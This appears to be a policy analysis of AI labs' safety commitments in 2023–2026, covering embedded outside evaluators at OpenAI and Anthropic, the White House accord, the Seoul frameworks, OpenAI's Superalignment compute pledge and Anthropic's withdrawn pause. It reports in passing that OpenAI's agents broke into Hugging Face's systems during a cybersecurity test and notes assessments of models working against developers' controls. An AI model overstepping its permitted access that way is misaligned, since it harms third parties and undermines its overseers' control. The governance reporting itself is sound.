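Altman's pledge specified only one of the five elements of a defined guardrail, the level of access. He did not say who the evaluators would be, when they would start, who would confirm that they had the promised access, or what would happen if they did not. The access standard is loose, since a lab does not show every employee everything. But it has some content, because an ordinary employee can usually read internal messages and talk to a colleague without asking the company first.

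Anthropic's pledge was more detailed, with a duration and a list of tasks, but it also came before the arrangements were in place. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as already giving this access. The company named its first evaluator six days later.

### Access before the pledges

Evaluators had worked with the labs' internal models well before September. From 16 February to 16 March, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, all four let METR test their most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

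OpenAI then tried embedding outside evaluators. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

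Outside researchers had less time to investigate the year's most serious incident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Three researchers had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI had therefore begun to embed evaluators before Altman promised it. His pledge added the prospect of broader access.

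### The terms OpenAI agreed in November

Soon after the pledge, on 22 September, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles included time to fix problems before findings were published. Assessors commonly allow this time when a finding could help an attacker, but in this case OpenAI was setting the terms of its own assessment.

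On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their staff are to be embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a lab with access to some of its systems and staff. OpenAI said they would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. The company provides what it agrees a particular study requires, whereas an employee-like standard would start from what staff can normally see and require a justification for any exception.

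The table compares the pledges with the terms that OpenAI and the assessors have described and that journalists have reported. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at some stage of its training.

| Measure | Pledges of 12 September | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Amodei: permanent. Altman: no term given | Four months, with a team of six | No fixed term reported | No fixed term reported; the first phase covers one training run | Six weeks from early December |
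| Scope | Amodei: safety practices, incidents, alignment in training. Altman: "the same" | Whether models work against their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Models and records | Like an employee's | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | Models' internal workings | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
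| Talking to staff | Like an employee's | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only with its knowledge | Unclear | Unclear | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Internal messages | Like an employee's | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| Publication | Amodei: evaluators report on incidents | Two reports, after possible redactions | Findings as work proceeds; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Findings, after possible redactions | One report, after possible redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

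The assessors' access differs most from an employee's in the limits on whom they can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that nobody had access to the company's Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an OpenAI engineer who is not on the approved list approaches an Apollo assessor with a worry about a training run, the assessor must tell OpenAI before discussing it in any substance. An engineer who doesn't want her managers to know therefore has good reason not to approach the assessor. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak with people who are not on the list.

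Apollo also cannot freely publish what employees tell it. It must either establish the information independently or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

The rules on redaction are better than they were in July. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold data from the assessors for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not because the data might embarrass it. Those reasons are broad, and OpenAI decides when they apply. Apollo's right to publicly describe the conditions of its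 work protects it, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that right an essential part of the pilot.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

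Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. This restriction matters because some of the most serious risks may arise in those models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, will receive Transluce's findings without redactions. Transluce can also bring the committee any disputes about access. Directors could therefore learn of a problem in an unreleased model, but the public would have to rely on their response.

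Transluce states that its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Because Transluce signed the agreement and has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, its statement is stronger evidence than outsiders' complaints. Apollo also accepted less than it had recently called necessary. On 29 September it wrote that meaningful external testing required "employee-equivalent access", but seven weeks later it described its own agreement as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation.

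### What METR proposed

In October, METR had proposed a way for outsiders to look for misaligned behaviour in a lab's models. OpenAI describes it as a broad survey of misalignment. Mother Jones reports that, for experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example, according to thezvi. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that METR's approach to incidents involves reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

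METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrower assessment. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in a single run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful actions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The two organisations have agreed only preliminarily to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, because they have not settled its scope. The published description of the first phase does not include a review of past incidents.

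Within the chosen run, METR sets its own priorities, can sample checkpoints and transcripts, and can change its searches as it learns more. The run is OpenAI's largest, so OpenAI has not steered METR towards something trivial. But a finding of no misbehaviour would apply only to that run. METR might not see misbehaviour that arose in a smaller run or while staff were using a model internally.

### A retreat or a first phase

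Critics regard the November terms as a retreat. Tomek Korbak, one of three dismissed OpenAI safety researchers who criticised the programme, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise". thezvi praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but concludes that their access is nothing like an employee's. He adds that none of the four projects tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

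This last criticism may matter more than the missing Slack access. The first task on Amodei's list was to verify that a lab does what it says. Apollo and METR will mainly study how models behave, and Transluce will study how good OpenAI's tests are. If a manager skipped a test that OpenAI's safety framework required before a release, one of these assessors might come across the omission, but none of them is assigned to look for it.

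OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said there were currently no standards for embedded evaluations.

Anthropic made the same point in September, writing that there were as yet no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. But both labs had existing proposals to draw on. In January 2026 AVERI, an auditing organisation led by OpenAI's former policy research head Miles Brundage, published a framework with four levels of assurance, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes. The framework, which has 47 co-authors, argued that a credible audit depends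 on deep, secure access to non-public information. Transluce will document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. These proposals have no legal force, but OpenAI could have adopted one or explained where it disagreed.

The lack of an industry standard also doesn't explain why OpenAI fell short of the standard Altman chose. OpenAI knows what access it gives a newly hired researcher, so it could have started with that access and listed the exceptions.

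A better defence is that assessors, unlike employees, publish what they find and may later work for a rival. Reuters has reported that labs worry about evaluators carrying proprietary information to competitors, according to CNA. A lab might reasonably offer wide access with strict limits on publication, or narrow access with few limits, but OpenAI has restricted both access and publication. Its protocols also include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which address the fear of leaks more directly than keeping assessors off Slack does.

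### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic moved faster, naming the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity. Anthropic conceded that many details were "still being worked out", so it too had made its promise before it knew how to carry it out.

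On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and talking to several other organisations.

On the measures in the table, Anthropic's stated terms are broader than OpenAI's. Anthropic pledged permanent access in September, whereas the two OpenAI pilots with a stated length last six weeks and four months. Anthropic said that embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow its decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. The evaluators' role also includes verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, a task no OpenAI assessor has.

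Most of this is based on Anthropic's own description. Apollo and Transluce have given their own accounts of their terms at OpenAI, including who approves a conversation. An equally detailed account from METR would show whether "employee-like" at Anthropic covers internal messages and unplanned conversations with staff.

METR's first publication after the October announcement reports work done under an earlier arrangement, so it cannot confirm the new access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report from August and did not have the access just announced. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

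Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises a problem of independence. On the day it was announced, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture and Anthropic have had a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide notes, and Anthropic pays directly for the evaluation. Accenture is large enough that losing one client would not ruin it, but its evaluators would still be criticising a business partner.

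METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has agreements with both labs, so it will be able to compare the access each gives it, but it can publish the comparison only if both labs allow it.

### The four layers of the White House accord

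Seventeen days after the pledges, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. It has four layers: internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee. Each company is responsible for its own layers, but the accord doesn't specify what happens if a company fails to act.

The layer of internal controls is the least defined. Until the signatories write standards for it, an outsider can hardly say that a company lacks a required control. A lab that already has a safety framework could point to that framework. The internal team and the auditor check this layer, so its strength depends on theirs.

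The internal team at least has a deadline, the end of 2026. But the accord does not say whether the team has the right to make any decisions, so a company could meet the deadline by renaming an existing group.

The external auditor is due by the same date, but two signatories describe its role differently. Anthropic says that companies pledged "to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under Anthropic's wording, a company could partner with an evaluator who studies its models but never examines its controls. OpenAI's wording is stricter, and its own programme only partly satisfies it. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and METR may examine its monitoring if the two sides agree on a scope.

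The fourth layer, oversight by a board committee, may require little from a company that already has one, such as OpenAI with its Safety and Security Committee. Outsiders can easily check that a committee exists, but they learn little from that about what it oversees or whether it can overrule management.

Illinois has defined an audit duty more fully than the accord does. In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2028, they must commission independent third-party audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. The accord's auditors are due a year earlier, so in 2027 its looser promise may be the only commitment to an outside audit that covers all six companies.

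### What the six signatories have done since

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone furthest in public, through their evaluator programmes. Both link those programmes to the accord, but both had promised embedded evaluators before signing it, so the idea did not originate there. The accord may have helped keep those promises from lapsing, since it gave each company a second public commitment to meet.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI appear to have announced nothing comparable since September, apart from the deadlines that the signatories accepted in December. Google and Meta had relevant experience, since both took part in METR's assessment early in the year. In August, researchers at Google DeepMind also described a pilot in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the prompts stops a developer from preparing a model for them, which on-site access does not do. Nvidia and xAI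 did not take part in METR's assessment, so they may have more work to do.

None of the four has broken the accord by staying quiet, because they have until the end of December to comply and a company may hire an auditor without announcing it. If the signatories do not publish who the auditors are and what those auditors may examine, outsiders will have to rely on each company's own claim that it complied.

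### Whether the early promise helped

OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators improved after the pledge. In the summer pilot, two researchers had three weeks under escort and could not independently disclose redactions. Apollo alone will have six people for four months, and it can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce can report every refusal of access. The pledge probably contributed, but there were other possible causes. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public, Anthropic was already letting METR in, and OpenAI's announcement came in the same week as a lawsuit from California's attorney general, who alleges a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. METR and Redwood had also said in October that they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

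The pledge helped more clearly by giving people a phrase to hold OpenAI to. Transluce used "employee-like" to tell the public what it had not received, and journalists and former staff made the same comparison within a day or two of the announcement. If Altman had promised only to "work more closely with outside evaluators", the November programme would have appeared to fulfil his promise.

But OpenAI also gained from settling the terms later. It shared the credit for the idea in September, when concern about Hugging Face was high, then reached separate agreements with four organisations that wanted access only it could give. An assessor that insisted on access to Slack risked getting nothing. The four got different lengths of stay and rights, which makes it harder for any of them to insist on a common minimum.

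The accord then gave OpenAI an easier standard to cite, since a lab that makes several vague promises can choose which one to be judged by. In its November post, OpenAI said that the assessments supported its commitments under the accord, and, as thezvi observes, it did not mention Altman's pledge. The programme looks like progress towards "independent assessments of our safety controls", but it falls short of "employee-like access".

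Haste seems to have had a different effect here than it may have had in the Pentagon deal. Altman matched Amodei's commitment on the day it appeared, and OpenAI then took nine weeks to agree on terms, which limited the promise. If OpenAI had settled the terms before announcing anything, it might have promised only what it later delivered. The assessors would probably have had no more access, and the public would have had less reason to ask for it. The harm from the early promise is to trust, because staff and assessors now have reason to discount the next one.

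OpenAI can still narrow the gap. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. That would come closer to checking OpenAI's own conduct than anything in the first phase, but they have not finalised the details.

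## Whether earlier safety commitments were kept

Most of the promises labs made in 2026 are too recent to judge, but labs have had more time to keep or break those they made in 2023 and 2024. If haste is the main reason safety commitments weaken, the ones companies prepared slowly and defined carefully should have lasted better.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies agreed with the White House on eight commitments, which they undertook "immediately". Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers and protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft.

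Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on the 30 yes-or-no indicators they had drawn from the text. Two of the researchers independently judged each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and backed each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on about three-quarters of the pairs, and the whole team discussed the rest. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

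The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Nvidia scored 50%, and Apple came last with 13%. Average scores varied even more across the eight commitments than across companies.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no models of this kind and passed automatically |
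| Reporting publicly on models | 64% | All 16 companies reported what their models could do |
| Researching risks to society | 55% | Only two companies showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government |
| Testing models for dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk the text listed |
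| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies earned nothing |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67% |

Wang and colleagues give two averages for weight security because they treat Palantir inconsistently. In the text, they list it among eleven companies with no points, which produces an average of 17%, but they give it full marks in the chart, which produces 23%.

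One of the lowest scores was for "empowering trust and safety teams", the promise that would have given safety staff the most influence. To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and publish evidence that it had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection did so. They had made safety assessments part of preparing to launch a model and had authorised their teams to block malicious users. OpenAI, which scored highest overall, did not earn the point.

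A company can miss a point without having broken a commitment. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company that guards its model weights well has good reason not to explain how. A point can also make a company look better than it is. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some companies may also have already been doing what they went on to promise. OpenAI's 83% is therefore a better measure of how much it documented than of how much the commitments changed its behaviour.

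The study's findings broadly agree with an earlier check. A year after the first signatures, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on testing and watermarking but less evidence that companies shared information or helped outsiders report flaws.

The scores also provide a rough test of the claim that rushed deals weaken safety commitments. All eight commitments come from one three-page document, so the White House and the companies presumably drafted them over much the same period, but their average scores range from about 17% to 92%. Drafting speed cannot explain much of that spread. Incentives seem to explain more. Every company described its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them, but far fewer published evidence of costly security work that customers never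 see.

Companies that had longer to study the text did not do better either. The July signatories averaged 69%, while the September group, which could have read the published commitments for two months before signing, averaged 45%. Apple had a year and scored lowest, though it also had only five months between signing and the study's cut-off date. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing business practices. These comparisons don't show whether haste made the whole document vague. Judging that would require knowing how long the drafting took, which neither side has said.

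### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each made a more concrete commitment, to publish a safety framework setting out the level at which a risk became intolerable. According to the law firm Freshfields, each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. By then, the UK government had added more companies to the original list in its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

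Nine days after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise.

More companies have since published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, counts twelve companies with published policies, out of twenty that had by then made the commitment. The twelve include all six signatories of the 2026 White House accord. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that six of the other eight had published no framework (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI). IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. By this count, ten of the original sixteen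 companies have published what they promised.

These counts cover only publication, and METR says that listing a framework is not an endorsement of its contents. A company could publish a weak framework, or publish a strong one and later ignore it, and still appear among the twelve. The more important promise is to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Outsiders can't check that promise from the framework alone, because they would also need to know how the company measured the model's risks and what it decided.

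Lack of time does not explain the missing frameworks well. The original signatories had almost nine months to write them, and several still had not published one long after the deadline. The deadline did at least allow the Midas Project to say when a company was late. The 2023 commitments had no deadline, and the first systematic scores appeared two years after the first companies signed.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

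In July 2023, OpenAI made one of the year's most specific safety promises. It pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new Superalignment team, which would study how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Computing power, or compute, is scarce inside a lab because researchers need it for almost every experiment, so the pledge seemed to require a real sacrifice.

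Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received the promised compute. Half a dozen people familiar with its work said it got far less, through the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Quartz cites reports that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. In May 2024, ten months after the pledge, OpenAI dissolved the team as its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware.

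The pledge did not make clear how the 20% would be calculated. One source told Fortune that the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The New Yorker's figure would be a serious shortfall under the first two readings but roughly on schedule under the third. The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount was fixed and would have become a smaller percentage of the total as the company acquired more chips.

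The public evidence against OpenAI comes from unnamed sources, though several of them agree. The company has said little in reply. It did not immediately respond to Quartz, and Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which doesn't address the missing compute. If OpenAI believes it kept the pledge, it could publish how much compute the team received each quarter.

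It is unclear whether haste contributed. OpenAI has not said publicly how long it spent on the pledge, but adding a yearly amount would have taken one more sentence. Its leaders may not have thought to include a schedule, or may have preferred to stay flexible. A simpler explanation may be that OpenAI divided up its chips every quarter, and giving more to the Superalignment team would have left less for everyone else. A schedule would have let the team show within a few months that it was getting less than promised, but the team would still have needed someone with the power to correct the allocation.

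Wang and colleagues could not have found this shortfall because their study excluded press reports. They gave OpenAI the point for advancing AI safety research, although the team was dissolved during the period they assessed.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had much more detailed terms. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes it as the first frontier safety framework and reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy set capability thresholds, such as enough biological knowledge to help someone build a weapon. Before a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to prepare a stricter set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards were not ready, it would pause development and deployment.

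Anthropic has not said how long it spent on the first version, but it kept revising the policy for years afterwards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists revisions in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025. Anthropic does not appear to have rushed version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, reviewed an early draft, and Anthropic's board approved the policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's summary of a report in TIME. Version 3.0 came out in the same week as the company's clash with the Pentagon, but the early draft suggests that the change was under way before the dispute peaked.

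In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It now says it will delay development only if it believes that it is leading the AI race and that the catastrophic risks are significant. It kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It turned some stronger future safeguards, including protection against states stealing model weights, into industry-wide recommendations. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding.

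Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies finish only after more powerful models have appeared.
- The company had hoped that its thresholds would encourage governments to act, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
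- Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cites a RAND report which found that the highest security standard, SL5, is "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers could take the lead, and it could lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Transformer that a company which simply stopped would lack "any real credibility to talk about risks at all" (*The end of voluntary pauses*). Anthropic also argues that the old rules gave staff a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

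Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, accepts that the argument is logical on its own terms but objects to how Anthropic presents it. The policy says that Anthropic "cannot" commit to some measures alone, and he thinks "will not" would be more accurate. The point about SL5 partly supports him. Promising to meet a standard is pointless if no company can meet it. But Anthropic also changed SL4, the next lower standard, to a recommendation, and the RAND finding does not show that SL4 is impossible to meet. Anthropic seems to have made that change more because of cost and competition than because it could not meet the standard.

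Other critics worry more about trust. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic could answer that the pause had always been conditional. A footnote in the old policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Williams and Freund accept this but say that Anthropic gave people the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

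The history of that footnote counts against the idea that more drafting time produces firmer commitments. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, broadened it to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had therefore weakened the pause more than a year before dropping it. Each revision allowed the company to add exceptions as well as make the policy more precise.

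Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They consider two ways Anthropic could have kept the promise instead. It could have actually paused, which they had already thought unlikely, or it could have used the exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that each new model added little risk. They prefer a company that openly admits what it will not do. They still worry that rivals will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding any new disclosures. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum staffing level for its safety goals.

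It is fairer to say that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause than that it broke it, because it rewrote the policy before publicly reaching a point at which it would have had to stop. It had also kept an earlier part of the policy by activating ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025, and it says that it developed better classifiers to comply. But this distinction was little help to people who relied on the pause, since Anthropic withdrew the promise when, by its own account, its models had "clearly approached" some of the thresholds.

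Version 3.0 is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds. On its voluntary commitments page, updated in July 2026, Anthropic still presents the policy as one way it meets the Seoul commitments. It also lists a separate framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with new laws such as California's SB 53. These laws require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic counts this as one of the original policy's successes.

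### Seven commitments compared

The table below compares these four commitments with the three from 2026. The third column shows how many elements of a fully defined guardrail each commitment has, out of five: conduct, responsibility, start, checking and consequences. An element counts if an outsider could apply the published terms without asking the company what they meant. Responsibility counts only if the terms name a person or body inside the company, and checking counts only if someone other than the party being restrained does it. These counts are judgements, and another reader might put a count one higher or lower.

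| Commitment | Time spent drafting | Elements defined when announced | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Not known | 1 of 5: start | Companies averaged 53% on published evidence |
| OpenAI's compute pledge, July 2023 | Not known | 1 of 5: conduct, though not how to calculate the 20% | Reportedly not kept; OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, September 2023 | Not known for the first version; 29 months of revision until version 3.0 | At least 3 of 5: conduct at the nearer levels, responsible officer, trigger | ASL-3 safeguards introduced; promise to pause withdrawn |
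| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Not known | 2 of 5: conduct, deadline | 12 of 20 signatories had published frameworks by December 2025 |
| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, February 2026 | Apparently days or a few weeks | 3 of 5: start, monitoring by OpenAI, right to terminate | Surveillance wording strengthened within days; compliance unknown |
| OpenAI's evaluator pledge, September 2026 | Less than a day | 1 of 5: level of access | Narrower access agreed in November |
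| White House accord, September 2026 | Not known | 2 of 5: responsible bodies, outside auditor | First deadlines fall at the end of 2026 |

The second column has too few entries to support any firm claim about speed. Outsiders have drafting-time estimates for only two of the seven commitments, both of which OpenAI drafted quickly. Anthropic's policy is the closest to a slow case, but the long work on it came after the announcement. So nobody can use these cases to compare a hurried commitment with one that a lab prepared patiently before announcing it.

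These cases provide some discouraging evidence on whether well-defined promises last longer. Anthropic's policy was among the best defined of the seven, but the company still withdrew its central promise. The Seoul signatories had a clear task and a deadline, but eight of the twenty had not completed the task ten months after that deadline. The compute pledge fared worst, possibly because it had no schedule, though there are other possible reasons.

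Clear terms seem to have helped people detect failures more than prevent them. Anthropic's promise to pause ended on 24 February 2026, and anyone can read the old and new versions and dispute the company's reasons. With OpenAI's compute pledge, outsiders can't tell which day the company fell behind, or even whether it formally did.

Competition between labs and demand for chips explain the broken and withdrawn promises at least as well as haste does. The Superalignment team needed chips that other teams also wanted. Anthropic says it could not reasonably stop while its rivals continued, and Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. In both the Superalignment and Anthropic cases, the lab made its promise before it became hard to keep. More drafting time would have helped only if the drafters had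 used it to decide what the lab would do when that happened, and had written the decision into the terms.

All seven commitments are also well known, some of them because they went wrong. A lab that quietly keeps a promise rarely makes news. For example, Anthropic's introduction of ASL-3 safeguards drew less argument than its decision to drop the pause, although both came from the same policy. OpenAI appears in six of the rows and Anthropic in four, so the rows reflect the habits of a few companies more than those of the industry.

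A sounder test would start with every commitment a lab made over several years, including routine ones, and record how long each took to prepare. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for publishing a page that lists its commitments alongside what it did to meet them, and suggest that other major labs do the same. Such pages would make commitments easier to find, but outsiders would still have to check them because each lab would be reporting on itself.

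## How staff objections reach decision-makers

Employees can often tell that a lab is falling short of a commitment long before outsiders can. Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, knew they were short of chips well before journalists did. Such knowledge helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. An employee with an objection can raise it in conversation, file a formal report, sign an open letter, resign, or take it to someone outside the company. The later options in this list tend to do the employee more harm.

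### Internal discussion

Safety staff raise objections with colleagues and managers in their ordinary work, and some of these objections reach the company's top leaders. In the summer of 2026 Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wanted labs to avoid new designs in which models would write out less of their reasoning. He posted a link to a proposal on the subject in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August he and some colleagues had drafted a similar proposal, and he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI's research leaders have since said they agree that the industry needs a commitment of this kind.

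Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two other employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprinted New York Times report, says the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The Times saw the messages, so the exchange is well documented. The claim that OpenAI then added no security protocols comes from the two employees, whom the newspaper did not name. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. OpenAI does seem to have put speed ahead of a safety objection in this case, but it was hurrying to release a product, and no governance deal was involved.

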